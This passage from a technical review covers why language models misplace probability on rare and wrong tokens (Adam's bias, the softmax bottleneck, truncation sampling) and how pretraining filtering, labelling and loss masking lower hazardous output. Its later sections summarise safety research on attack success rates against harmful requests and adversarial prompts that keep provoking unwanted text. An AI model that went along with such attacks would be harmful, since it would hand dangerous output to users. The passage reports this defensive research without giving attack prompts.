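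A unigram model with 5,000 tokens showed the same pattern. Near κ = 5, the formula predicts that tokens get 22% of their correct probability, but with RMSProp they got about 3%. But between κ = 0.2 and κ = 1, tokens got slightly more probability than their frequency, the opposite of the prediction. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the bias above κ = 1 but not its size.

The most relevant test used a small neural language model. Kar generated its training text from a process in which each token depended only on the one before, so the true probabilities were known. Half of the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary never occurred. The comparison included two optimizers that should be free of the bias. AMSGrad divides by the largest value the running average has reached, so the divisor can't shrink between a token's appearances. Coupled Adam uses one divisor for the whole vocabulary. *Better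 Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) introduced it for another purpose.

For each token, Kar averaged the probability the model gave it over all training contexts, divided that average by the token's frequency, and took the logarithm. A value of zero means the average probability matches the token's frequency. Rare tokens here are those expected to appear in fewer than one in 20 batches.

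| Optimizer | Rare tokens: mean log ratio | Unused tokens: mean log probability | KL divergence from the true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | −0.22 | −13.5 | 0.094 |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | −2.72 | −27.4 | 0.228 |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | −0.06 | −21.7 | 0.159 |
| AMSGrad, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | −0.14 | −16.4 | 0.124 |
| Coupled Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | −0.18 | −13.2 | 0.124 |

A mean log ratio of −2.72 means that rare tokens typically got about 7% of the probability they should have had. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.999 increased this to about 94%. SGD has no such bias in theory, but its mean log ratio was −0.22, or about 80% of the correct probability. Kar attributes this gap to unfinished training and does not interpret differences smaller than it.

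Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ also made the unused tokens about a million times less likely than SGD did. This is good for sampling, since those tokens are all wrong. But the same setting took most of the probability away from rare tokens that did occur in the text. Averages over all contexts cannot show whether the model underestimated rare tokens in contexts where they belonged or only in contexts where they didn't.

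In the last column, the optimizers with the largest bias fitted the true distribution worst, but Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ had almost no bias on rare tokens and still fitted it much worse than SGD. Something other than this bias must account for part of the difference in fit, and Kar did not measure how much of the difference came from rare tokens.

These results all come from a single-author preprint dated 30 September 2026, whose small synthetic experiments take less than two hours in total on an ordinary processor. Kar leaves open whether the bias is measurable in large language models. With millions of tokens per batch, κ exceeds 1 only for extremely rare tokens, so the theory predicts little effect in most large pretraining runs. Glentis and colleagues report a result that fits this prediction. With about half a million tokens per batch, raising $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.999 did not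 improve a 130-million-parameter model, and its validation loss rose slightly, from 3.11 to 3.15. This is weak evidence because a bias confined to very rare tokens would hardly change the average loss.

The effect is more plausible in fine-tuning, where batches are often much smaller. With 10,000 tokens per batch and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, κ exceeds 1 for any token rarer than one in 200,000. In a vocabulary of 128,000, the average frequency is one in 128,000, and most tokens are far rarer than that. But fine-tuning runs are also short, and may end before the probabilities get close to where they would settle.

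### Faster learning and a lower final value

Kunstner and colleagues found that Adam is better at learning rare tokens, and Kar finds that it gives them too little probability. These results are compatible because Kunstner and colleagues measured how quickly the loss falls where a rare token is the right answer, whereas Kar calculates the token's final average probability.

One optimizer can quickly approach a slightly wrong value, while another approaches the right value so slowly that training ends first. For the example token with κ = 1, Adam would bring the probability close to 77% of the correct value and hold it there. SGD would move toward the correct value but might cover only a small part of the distance. Kunstner and colleagues similarly note that in their simplified model, Adam and sign descent with a fixed step size need not converge and can oscillate around the best solution,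 but they do much better early in training.

For large models, the evidence on Adam's speed is stronger because it comes from real text and several architectures, while the evidence for a biased final value comes only from synthetic data. A developer could avoid the bias without giving up Adam's speed. Kar's suggestions for doing this include a higher $\beta_2$, larger batches, and a shared divisor in the output layer.

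### Effects on the output layer's vectors

In a full model, these pushes act on a token's column in the output layer, also called its output embedding. Each small downward push moves the column away from the current hidden vector, and each appearance of the token moves it closer. A rare token seldom appears, so nearly all of its steps are downward pushes.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested the effect of these pushes by switching off parts of the gradient. They trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and treated the least frequent 20% of the vocabulary as rare. In normal training, the columns crowd into a narrow range of directions, which they measured with a score that is 1 when the columns spread evenly in all directions. Freezing the columns of rare tokens at their random starting values raised the score from 0.29 to 0.74, which suggests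 that the rare columns had caused much of the crowding among the others. Predictions of common tokens improved slightly, but predictions of rare tokens got much worse, with their perplexity (*e* raised to the average loss) rising from 814 to 3,018.

They then blocked only the pushes from contexts where another rare token came next, which lowered the perplexity of rare tokens only to 645. Blocking only the pushes from contexts where a more common token came next lowered it to roughly a tenth of that. Most of the damage therefore came from ordinary text in which the rare token was absent.

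Yu and colleagues used this to design a training method that weakens these pushes without removing them. In a larger model, perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. The model also predicted 345 different rare tokens, up from 91, compared with 300 in the human text. Weakening the pushes could also leave more probability on rare tokens in contexts where they are wrong, and this would barely affect overall perplexity.

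Adam also shifts the columns as a group. The logit gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the columns' gradients do too, and SGD never changes the average column. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show that Adam does change it, because Adam's divisor differs between tokens. They found that the average of squared gradients is roughly proportional to token frequency, so Adam enlarges the steps of rare tokens most. Those steps mostly point away from the current hidden vector, so the columns drift in a common direction.

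Coupled Adam's shared divisor stops the drift. In a 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, it reduced the length of the average vector from 82% to 3% of a typical vector's length, and test loss fell from 3.03 to 2.97. The amount of training data seems to matter, since a 760-million-parameter model trained on only 5 billion tokens did no better with the change.

The drift alone does not change any probabilities, because adding the same vector to every column adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the softmax unchanged. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) removes the drift by subtracting the average column after each step. This keeps the logits smaller without changing the probabilities, loss or gradients, and so reduces rounding errors that can destabilize training. Centering does not remove Kar's bias, because that bias changes the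 differences between logits. The drift does affect predictions in models that use one matrix for both input and output, because it then moves the input vectors too.

A token's output column gets a gradient at every step, but its input vector gets one only when the token is in the batch, so rare tokens' input vectors are updated less often. In *TIDE*, a paper from Apple, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) derive a bound for SGD in which the ratio of a rare token's total squared gradient to a common token's is at most roughly proportional to the ratio of their frequencies. In their example of 200 billion training tokens, one of the rarest tokens would occur about 1,660 times and one of the most common about 1.66 billion times. The paper describes these figures as numbers of updates, but with its batches of 16,384 tokens, the whole run has only about 12 million steps. The common token therefore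 gets thousands of times as many updates as the rare one, not a million times as many. Adam also enlarges the steps of rare tokens, which offsets part of the difference in gradient size.

Jaiswal and colleagues add several tables of token vectors to the model and feed the vectors into every layer. In a model with a billion parameters, this lowered the loss by 0.70 nats on the rarest tenth of tokens and by 0.07 nats on the most common tenth. A drop of 0.70 nats roughly doubles the typical probability of the correct token. The tables also add parameters and give every layer direct access to the token's identity, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from more gradient.

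## Experiments on where the tail probability goes

Kar could measure the optimizer's bias because the training text came from a process with known probabilities. Nobody knows the true probabilities of natural text, so nobody can check directly whether a model gives an unlikely sentence too much or too little probability.

Suppose a model gives a token a probability of one in a million after a particular sentence. Telling whether the true probability is one in a million or one in ten million would require many millions of continuations of that sentence, and a collection of natural text usually contains only one. More text doesn't help much. LeBrun and colleagues estimated that even after 10 million phrases of three or more tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, the next phrase had a considerable chance of being new.

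Perplexity on held-out text, the usual measure of a model, does not settle this either, because wasted probability hardly changes the average loss, as the earlier calculation showed.

### A language with known probabilities

LeBrun and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing English with an artificial language. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text and used the model to define the language, so the true probability of any string was the probability the model assigned to it. They sampled from the model at a temperature of 0.85 to bring the language's entropy closer to that of natural text.

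They then trained new models on 1 million sequences from this language. These were GPT-2 models of two sizes and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. Another 500,000 sequences served as the test set. For each test sequence *x*, they calculated

$$\text{error}(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_L(x),$$

where $p_M$ is the new model's probability and $p_L$ the true one. An error of −0.69 means that the model gave the sequence half the probability it should have.

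All the models gave most test sequences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sequences. The medium GPT-2 did only slightly better than the small one, and the difference was usually within the margin of error.

The average error is negative for every imperfect model, because over sequences drawn from the true distribution it equals minus the forward KL divergence. It can also be negative when no probability has been lost overall. If a model gives half of a set of equally likely sentences 1.9 times their true probability and the other half 0.1 times, the set's total probability is exactly right, but the average error is −0.83. The more informative results are how the error varies with rarity and which strings get too much probability.

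After about five passes over the training data, the medium model's probabilities for the training sequences nearly matched the true ones, for both rare and common sequences. Its errors on new sequences never reached zero, and they stayed larger for rare sequences than for common ones.

### Which strings gain

If a model gives some sequences too little probability in total, it must give others too much. The extra probability did not go to the most common sequences, so LeBrun and colleagues looked at corrupted text. They applied 30 random edits to each test sequence, one after another, and each edit swapped two tokens or deleted, inserted or replaced one. They then computed the probability of each of the resulting 15 million strings under both the true language and a model.

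After a few edits the model's estimates were about right, and after more edits they were too high. The model therefore underestimated rare sentences but overestimated damaged strings that were equally rare in the true language. It also overestimated the probability of strings of about ten tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. Its tail was roughly the right size, but too much of the probability went to broken strings and too little to sentences.

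The experiment shows which strings gain probability, but not the total probability they receive. Even the broken strings have some true probability here, because the language comes from a softmax. "Well-formed" only means typical of the generator, whose output includes a sentence in which a woman's husband is called Elizabeth.

In a further experiment, models trained on 500,000 fresh sequences in each of 60 rounds, 30 million in total. The medium model's perplexity on the artificial language was 21.6, down from 25.4 with 1 million sequences. The errors on test sequences fell at first, then levelled off for most of the distribution. The damaged-text results come from this better-trained model, so the overestimation persisted with thirty times as much data. GPT-2 models pretrained on real text and then fine-tuned on the artificial language made the same kind of errors. These runs show that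 improvement stopped under one training recipe, but they don't rule out that enough data could remove the errors.

The largest model in the study was GPT-2 large, with 774 million parameters, and no sequence was longer than 128 tokens. Current models are far larger, so the size of their errors may differ. Zucchet and colleagues compared two OLMo 2 models, which are larger than GPT-2 large, and found a broadly similar pattern, but they did not know the true distribution.

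LeBrun and colleagues note that their artificial language probably has less structure than a real one, but they expected it to be easier to learn than English because the new models had the same architecture as the generator. Because a medium GPT-2 with the right weights would reproduce the language exactly, the medium model's errors came from training and not from a limit on what the architecture can express.

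### A trained model as a smoothed distribution

Hewitt and colleagues explain misplaced probability by treating a trained model as a mixture:

$$p(i) = \lambda\, q(i) + (1-\lambda)\, u(i).$$

Here *q* is the true distribution, *u* is a smoothing distribution that is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. Giving every token a little probability protects a model from the very large cross-entropy losses that unexpected tokens would otherwise cause. Hewitt and colleagues add that large models often train on each text only once, so every step uses new text with more unexpected tokens.

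Hewitt and colleagues showed how much damage a smoothing term can do by mixing a uniform distribution into a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. The text turned into nonsense as soon as the sampler drew a word from the uniform distribution. That word created a four-word context that had never occurred in training, so the model could then only sample from the uniform distribution. A neural model can recover more easily because it learns across similar contexts.

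In this picture, each wrong token gets very little probability. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so if λ is 0.8 and *u* varies by at most 50% from uniform, no wrong token can have a probability above about 6 in a million, though together the wrong tokens could hold nearly 20%. A cutoff at that level would remove all the wrong tokens, along with any correct tokens that are just as unlikely.

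Hewitt and colleagues also assume that the smoothing is weaker where the true distribution is spread over many tokens. Their truncation rule, η-sampling, uses this assumption. It cuts tokens whose probability is below the smaller of a fixed limit ε and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,e^{-h}$, where *h* is the entropy of the model's distribution. Suppose 2,000 tokens are equally likely, at 0.0005 each. With ε = 0.0009, a fixed limit would remove all of them, but the η rule lowers the limit to about 0.000015 and keeps them.

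They call this their most tenuous assumption, and the evidence on it is mixed. LeBrun and colleagues' results support it: when they varied the temperature of their artificial language from 0.70 to 1.15, models fitted the flatter versions better. Zucchet and colleagues found the opposite when they compared contexts with many and few possible continuations. The difference may be due to the experiments' designs. Most words in Zucchet and colleagues' artificial text had a true probability of zero in any given context, whereas every token in LeBrun and colleagues' language had a nonzero probability. Raising the temperature of that language also raised its true tail probabilities, bringing them closer to those of a model that spreads probability too evenly.

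The best cut-offs suggest that real errors are less evenly spread than in the idealized mixture. When Finlayson and Koller tuned a fixed cut-off on four sizes of GPT-2, two sizes did best at 0.0009, about 150 times the 6 in a million calculated above, even though lower values were available. Either some wrong tokens get much more than a uniform share, or the quality score they used goes up when unlikely but correct tokens are removed.

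### The softmax bottleneck

Some errors may come from the shape of the output layer. A model computes tens or hundreds of thousands of logits from a much shorter hidden vector, which limits the distributions it can produce.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) made the argument precise. A model's log-probabilities form a table with one row per context and one column per token. To produce each row, the model takes a weighted sum of *d* fixed rows, using the *d* numbers in the hidden vector as weights, and the softmax then subtracts the same constant from every entry. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce every row in it. The model's rows are all weighted sums of the *d* fixed rows and one row of equal entries, so the table's rank is at most *d* + 1. For Llama 3.1 405B that limit is 16,385, while a table with 128,000 columns can have a rank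 of up to 128,000.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if the true table has a higher rank than *d* + 1, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, whatever its weights. The paper only hypothesizes that natural language has such a high rank. The proof does not establish how large the errors are or which tokens they affect.

A small example makes the limit easier to see. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) mentions the parallelogram that the vectors for "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" can form. Suppose the vectors for "king" and "woman" add up to exactly the same vector as those for "queen" and "man". The logits then obey the same equation in every context, so

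$$p(\text{king})\,p(\text{woman}) = p(\text{queen})\,p(\text{man}).$$

If the embeddings of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form an exact parallelogram, the model cannot give "king" and "woman" equal probability and the other two words none, even in a context that calls for it. When "king" and "woman" are equally likely, "queen" and "man" together get at least as much probability as "king" and "woman" together. In real models the parallelogram is only approximate, so the constraint is looser. But the example shows that the bottleneck can put probability on a few related tokens as well as spread it thinly over the tail.

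The bottleneck need not affect the probability of the most likely token. *Lost in Backpropagation* proves that a hidden vector of only two numbers can give the top token the right probability, to any desired precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. For example, the tokens' output vectors can be placed evenly around a circle, so that a hidden vector pointing at one of them gives that token the highest logit. As the hidden vector's length increases from zero, where all tokens are equally likely, the chosen token's probability rises towards 1, so some length gives exactly the right probability. The rest of the probability goes to the token's neighbours on the circle, whether or not they make sense.

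The paper also cites a 2026 result by Ronen Basri and David Jacobs that extends this from the top token to more complex truncated distributions. So a model with a short hidden vector could in principle get the likely tokens right and confine its errors to the others. These are proofs that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

### What a cut-off can guarantee

Finlayson and Koller's guarantee for truncation, mentioned earlier, holds if a model does not underestimate any token too severely. Suppose the model gives every token at least a share *r* of its true probability. Both distributions sum to 1, so any excess on token *i* must come out of the other tokens:

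$$p(i) - q(i) = \sum_{k \neq i} \big(q(k) - p(k)\big) \le (1-r)\sum_{k \neq i} q(k) \le 1-r.$$

A token whose true probability is zero can therefore have a model probability of at most 1 − *r*. If the sampler only allows tokens with a model probability above that value, every token it picks has a nonzero true probability.

The proof assumes only a limit on how far the model underestimates any token's probability, whatever causes the errors, but that limit is demanding. For the proof to guarantee that a cut-off of 0.0009 is safe, the model would have to give every token at least 99.91% of its true probability. If the model gives some token only half its true probability, the guaranteed cut-off rises to 0.5, which would remove nearly every token in most contexts. In Kar's experiment with Adam, rare tokens typically got about 7% of their true probability, which would put the cut-off at 0.93.

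Practical cut-offs can be much lower because the proof covers the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability goes to one wrong token. If a model misplaces 10% of its probability and spreads it evenly over 50,000 tokens, each gets 2 in a million. Hewitt and colleagues' mixture describes this even spread. The guarantee explains why a cut-off can work, but the low cut-offs used in practice depend on errors being spread out.

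### Using the output layer to find wrong tokens

A cut-off also cannot remove a bad token while keeping a good one that has a lower probability. Finlayson and Koller show that the output layer sometimes contains enough information to do this.

Their method starts from the gradient on the hidden vector, which is $W(p - q)$, where *W* is the output layer's matrix with one column per token. If training has found the best hidden vector for a context, this gradient is zero, so

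$$W p = W q.$$

The true distribution *q* is unknown, but it must satisfy this equation. The equation sets *d* conditions on a distribution over a much larger vocabulary, so many distributions satisfy it. Finlayson and Koller add the assumption that no token's true probability exceeds the model's by more than a chosen factor. They then check whether any distribution that meets all these conditions gives token *i* a probability of zero. If none does, the token must be a possible continuation, and the sampler accepts it. Otherwise, the sampler rejects it and draws again.

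The toy example has three tokens and a one-number hidden vector. The output layer multiplies that number by 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29 to get the three logits. With a hidden value of 2.55, the model's probabilities are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Suppose each true probability is at most 1.9 times the model's. The distribution 0, 0.70 and 0.30 satisfies all the conditions, so the first token's true probability might be zero. No distribution that satisfies them gives zero to the second or third token. The sampler therefore rejects the first token but accepts the third, even though the model gives the first a higher probability.

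In GPT-2 XL, the same thing happens after the word "Taylor". The model gives "Sw" a probability of 0.0022 and the surname "Hanson" 0.0017, but the sampler rejects "Sw" and accepts "Hanson". Finlayson and Koller suggest that "Sw" is probable mainly because its output vector resembles that of "Swift", the most likely next token. The sampler also rejects the surname "Martin" and the word "also", which could both follow "Taylor", so a rejection does not prove that a token is wrong.

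Each check required solving a large system of constraints, which took more than a minute even with commercial software. Keeping only the 20 most important directions in the output layer cut the time to about a second. High-probability tokens can skip the check, which brings the average to around 0.1 seconds per token.

Finlayson and Koller compared the method with η-sampling, using settings that rejected the same share of human text. In restrictive settings close to greedy decoding, the new method scored about 2 to 3 points higher out of 100 on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. This held for all four sizes of GPT-2. In less restrictive settings no method was consistently best, and human judges preferred the new method only narrowly. Adding back some of the constraints improved the scores, which is evidence that the information in the output layer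 matters.

This supports the claim that the bottleneck causes some errors in GPT-2. It is less clear how far this applies to current models, because their hidden vectors are many times longer than GPT-2's, which have 700 to 1,600 numbers. The method also assumes that training has found the best hidden vector for every context. LeBrun and colleagues' results make this doubtful, because their medium GPT-2 could have matched its target exactly and did not.

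### How the bottleneck affects learning

*Lost in Backpropagation* argues that the bottleneck also makes training less efficient. Backpropagation starts from the logit gradient, which has one number per token. To update the earlier layers, it converts this gradient into a gradient on the hidden vector, which has only one number per dimension of that vector. This conversion discards any part of the logit gradient that the output layer cannot transmit.

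The paper measured the lost part of the gradient on 10,000 web documents for models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. The norm (length) of the lost part was about 95–99% of the norm of the full gradient. The surviving part was therefore about 14–31% as long as the full gradient, rather than 1–5%, because the two parts are perpendicular and their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole. This agrees with the paper's other measurement, in which the cosine of the angle between the full gradient and the surviving part was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

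The drop in gradient norm also doesn't measure how much learning is lost. The output layer's weights get the full logit gradient, before any compression. The earlier layers get the compressed gradient, which is still the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden vector. The missing part describes logit changes that no adjustment of the hidden vector could make, such as raising one token's logit while leaving 128,000 others unchanged.

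Because of this limit, a change to the hidden vector that raises the correct token's logit also moves the logits of other tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, the surviving gradient still pushed the correct token up, but more of its length was in the unlikely tokens, where the paper describes it as noise. A training step can therefore raise the probability of some nonsense tokens. This is a possible source of misplaced probability, but the measurements of gradients and average loss do not show whether these effects cancel over many steps or leave a lasting excess in the tail.

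A training step cannot follow the logit gradient exactly, even when it also updates the output layer, because the changes it makes to the logits across many contexts have a combined rank of at most 2*d*, while the full gradient usually has a higher rank. In tests on trained models, updates through the hidden vectors reduced the loss by orders of magnitude less than equally large changes made directly to the logits. However, no model with this output layer can make those direct changes.

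#### The 2-billion-parameter runs

The paper tests how much the bottleneck matters in practice by comparing eight models with the same transformer layers and a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers. Before the output layer, each model converted this vector to one with between 32 and 4,096 numbers. Each model had about 2 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 billion tokens.

Wider models learned faster throughout. The widest reached the final loss of the narrowest after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the data. The average score on standard tests still differed by 0.55 points between widths of 2,048 and 4,096.

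These runs show that width matters, but they don't establish why. A narrow output layer weakens the gradient and also limits the distributions the model can express, and this limit is severe at a width of 32. The 16-fold difference therefore cannot be attributed to the gradient alone. The difference between widths of 2,048 and 4,096 is much smaller, but it is more relevant to real models.

#### The SpamLang test

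The paper separates the two effects with an artificial language called SpamLang, in which each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated throughout. A model only has to repeat the previous symbol, and the proof about the most likely token implies that a hidden vector of two or more numbers is enough to express this rule.

A small transformer with a hidden vector of 576 numbers learned the task when the vocabulary was small. As the vocabulary grew, the model learned more slowly and became more sensitive to the learning rate, and at the largest sizes it did not learn the task properly at any learning rate tested. With 131,072 symbols, it produced a jumble of symbols instead of repeating the first one.

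Limited expressive power cannot explain this failure, but the gradient or a shortage of examples per symbol could. All the runs used 41 million tokens, so each symbol occurred about 40,000 times with a vocabulary of 1,024 but only about 300 times with a vocabulary of 131,072. Those 300 occurrences came from far fewer sequences, since each sequence repeats a single symbol. The model also had to learn an input vector for every symbol. A stricter test would keep the number of examples per symbol constant.

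#### A second path for the gradient

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, provides better evidence. They added a component that can predict the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the text. It chooses among positions instead of all the tokens in the vocabulary, so it compresses the gradient much less. In a model with 135 million parameters, the ordinary output layer lost over 99% of the gradient's norm, while the new component preserved up to 85% at early positions.

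On SpamLang with about 512,000 symbols, an ordinary model was right 34% of the time, while models with the copying component solved the task at every vocabulary size. SpamLang consists entirely of copying, so this result alone proves little. Godey and Artzi ran two other checks on ordinary pretraining. Most of the benefit disappeared when they stopped the copying component's gradient from reaching the earlier layers. The component gave no improvement in models trained on single bytes, where the vocabulary of 257 is smaller than the hidden vector's dimension.

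Both results fit the idea that a compressed gradient slows learning, but they could have other explanations. Without the gradient, the earlier layers cannot adapt to the copying component, so it may copy less well. Copying a single byte is also less useful than copying a whole token. Still, the evidence is fairly good that the output layer makes training less efficient, at least in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Testing whether it also puts extra probability on bad tokens at the end of training would require a measurement like LeBrun and colleagues'.

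### What truncation can and cannot repair

Truncation works well against errors spread thinly over many tokens, because it removes them at every step, whatever their cause. In results that Hewitt and colleagues collected for four sizes of GPT-2, plain sampling scored 0.59, 0.37, 0.85 and 0.88 on MAUVE, from the smallest model to the largest. Top-p sampling scored higher at every size, between 0.87 and 0.94, and the gap was smallest for the largest model.

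Truncation may also have made the softmax bottleneck less noticeable. Finlayson and Koller measured the rank of GPT-2 XL's log-probability table on real text. Without truncation, the rank stopped growing at 1,600, the length of the hidden vector, but with truncation it grew far beyond that. They suggest that developers have had little reason to replace the output layer because truncation already hides many of its errors.

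Truncation also removes legitimate text. Top-p can exclude everything but "is" after "My name", and in GPT-2 large it allows only "Trump" after "Donald". Top-p also tends to produce repetition. When Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-2 large prompts that ended in a repeated phrase, the model continued the repetition in 47% of cases with top-p and in 26% with η-sampling. When human judges compared long documents, they preferred η-sampling 53% of the time and top-p 40%. Hewitt and colleagues warn that all truncation methods may stop a model from mentioning names and topics that are already rare.

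Truncation also does not restore probability to the rare sentences that LeBrun and colleagues found to be underestimated. It multiplies the probabilities of all the allowed tokens by the same factor, so errors in their relative sizes remain. If an unlikely but correct token falls below the cut-off, truncation sets its probability, which was already too low, to zero.

A cut-off also cannot remove a bad token that ranks above a good one without removing the good one. In the "Taylor" example, removing "Sw" means removing "Hanson" too. The basis-aware sampler can sometimes separate the two, but only when the error comes from the output layer and training has otherwise found the best hidden vector.

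Harmful answers are a different problem because they need not contain unlikely tokens. In the earlier impersonation example, the harmful answer began with "Sure", whose probability of 0.03 is more than 30 times the fixed cut-off of 0.0009. "Sure" is also a good way to begin an answer, so a method designed to reject impossible tokens should keep it. Truncation can even make the harmful answer slightly more likely, because it redistributes the probability of the removed tokens among those that remain.

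A higher cut-off would not solve this. It would have to be above 0.03 to block "Sure". After "My name is", the most likely continuation in GPT-2 XL is "David", with a probability of 0.011, so the same cut-off would leave no tokens.

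## Changing what the model sees or is graded on in pretraining

Truncation cannot block a harmful answer made of likely tokens. Making such an answer less likely requires changing the model, which can be done as early as pretraining. Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the data, so pretraining teaches the model to produce hazardous text about as often as it appears in similar contexts in the corpus. If 3% of the continuations of a passage are hazardous, the best fit gives them a total probability of 3%.

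Researchers have tried three ways to lower that figure, and all start with a classifier that flags hazardous text. Filtering deletes the flagged text. Conditional training keeps it but labels it, and users later prompt the model with the label for good text. Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens in the context but removes them from the loss.

Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the hazardous continuations and flags nothing else. Of every 100 continuations, 97 harmless and 0.3 hazardous ones remain unflagged, so the hazardous share falls to about 0.3%. Under all three methods, the best-fitting model gives hazardous continuations this probability. The methods differ in what the model learns from the flagged text. With filtering, it learns nothing from that text; with conditional training, it also becomes good at writing hazardous text after the label for flagged text; and with masking, it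 learns to use hazardous text as context for predicting other text.

The calculation only covers contexts that still occur in the training data. A filter that deletes whole documents often deletes the context too, and the model's probabilities in that context then depend on what it learned from the remaining data.

### Filtering out knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering pretraining data could keep a model ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

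The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, against 25% for guessing, so they added a stricter cloze test. It presents each answer to the model separately and compares the probabilities the model gives them, adjusted for length. The filtered models scored about at chance on the cloze test and did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. A score at chance means that the model does not favour the correct answer over the wrong ones, but the correct answer does not necessarily have a low probability.

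The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, over ten times as much as the post-training defences in the comparison withstood. But they did well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage with the answer in the prompt. Adding false documents about the same biology to the training data brought no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the documents contained enough real terminology to help with guessing.

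Filtering can also work on single tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and left it out of the loss. In the largest model, this raised the loss on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size.

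The factor of 7,000 describes the loss on medical text, which token filtering targets directly. The effect was also large on other tests. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and with token filtering, their free-form answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often.

### Filtering out harmful text in general

Filtering works less well against toxic or generally harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. They then instruction-tuned every model on data that included refusals, and finally fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the final model complied with.

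| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| Also with dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Also with moral lessons | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues attribute the higher rate after filtering to the model not learning how to respond to unsafe text it has never seen. The successful versions add text in which a sensitive topic leads to an explanation or a refusal, so good continuations become more frequent in those contexts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise adds synthetic text to an existing training mix, and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities.

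The timing of such additions matters too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models of the same size, each trained on 600 billion tokens. It introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% or 60% of training on safe text, or not at all. Before instruction tuning, and with top-k sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and the models that received the additions after 20% or 60% were the safest. The safe-only model lacked the added refusals as well as the harmful text, so this result does not isolate the effect of filtering. The comparison between 38.8% and 43.8% does isolate that effect, but the gap is only five points.

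### Labelling unwanted text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied conditional training to pretraining. They used an automatic classifier to score each sentence of a 3.32-billion-token corpus for toxicity, and put a marker for good or bad text in front of each sentence based on its score. They trained models with 124 million parameters on the whole corpus with ordinary cross-entropy. When they started each sample with the marker for good text, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, against 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. They used top-p sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which removes much of the tail, so the scores describe typical outputs and are weak evidence about the rarest ones.

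Korbak and colleagues also tried to reduce personal information in text and style errors in Python code. Across the three tasks, filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted output, but in two of them it reduced general ability more than any other method. Conditional training reduced general ability less because the model still learned from all the text. It also worked better when used throughout pretraining than when added later as a correction. For personal information, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with markers from the start and 0.0018 with markers only in the second half of training.

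The models remained vulnerable to hostile prompts despite the markers. Another language model wrote prompts to provoke unwanted output, and scores for such output rose over ten rounds for every method without levelling off. One would expect this if the model can still write the bad text and the marker only makes it less likely.

Maini and colleagues used the label to detect harmful text during generation. In training, they inserted copies of a warning token at random positions in harmful passages, making up 5% of each passage's length. During generation, a search procedure called SafeBeam extends several candidate texts at once and checks how likely the warning token is to come next in each. It discards the half where the token is most likely, then keeps the most probable of the remaining texts. With this procedure and all the added text, the attack success rate after the mathematics fine-tuning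 was about 8%.

A model that saw the warning token only during instruction tuning had a rate of about 30%. That model had standard pretraining, so it also lacked the refusals and rewritten text, which may explain part of the gap. Sam and colleagues found that SafeBeam worked best when the warnings and other changes began at the start of pretraining, although a later start worked better with ordinary sampling.

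### Leaving tokens in the context but out of the loss

A model may need to recognise toxic text without producing it, for example to moderate comments. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, separate the two by computing the loss only on unflagged tokens:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t\ \text{not flagged}} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

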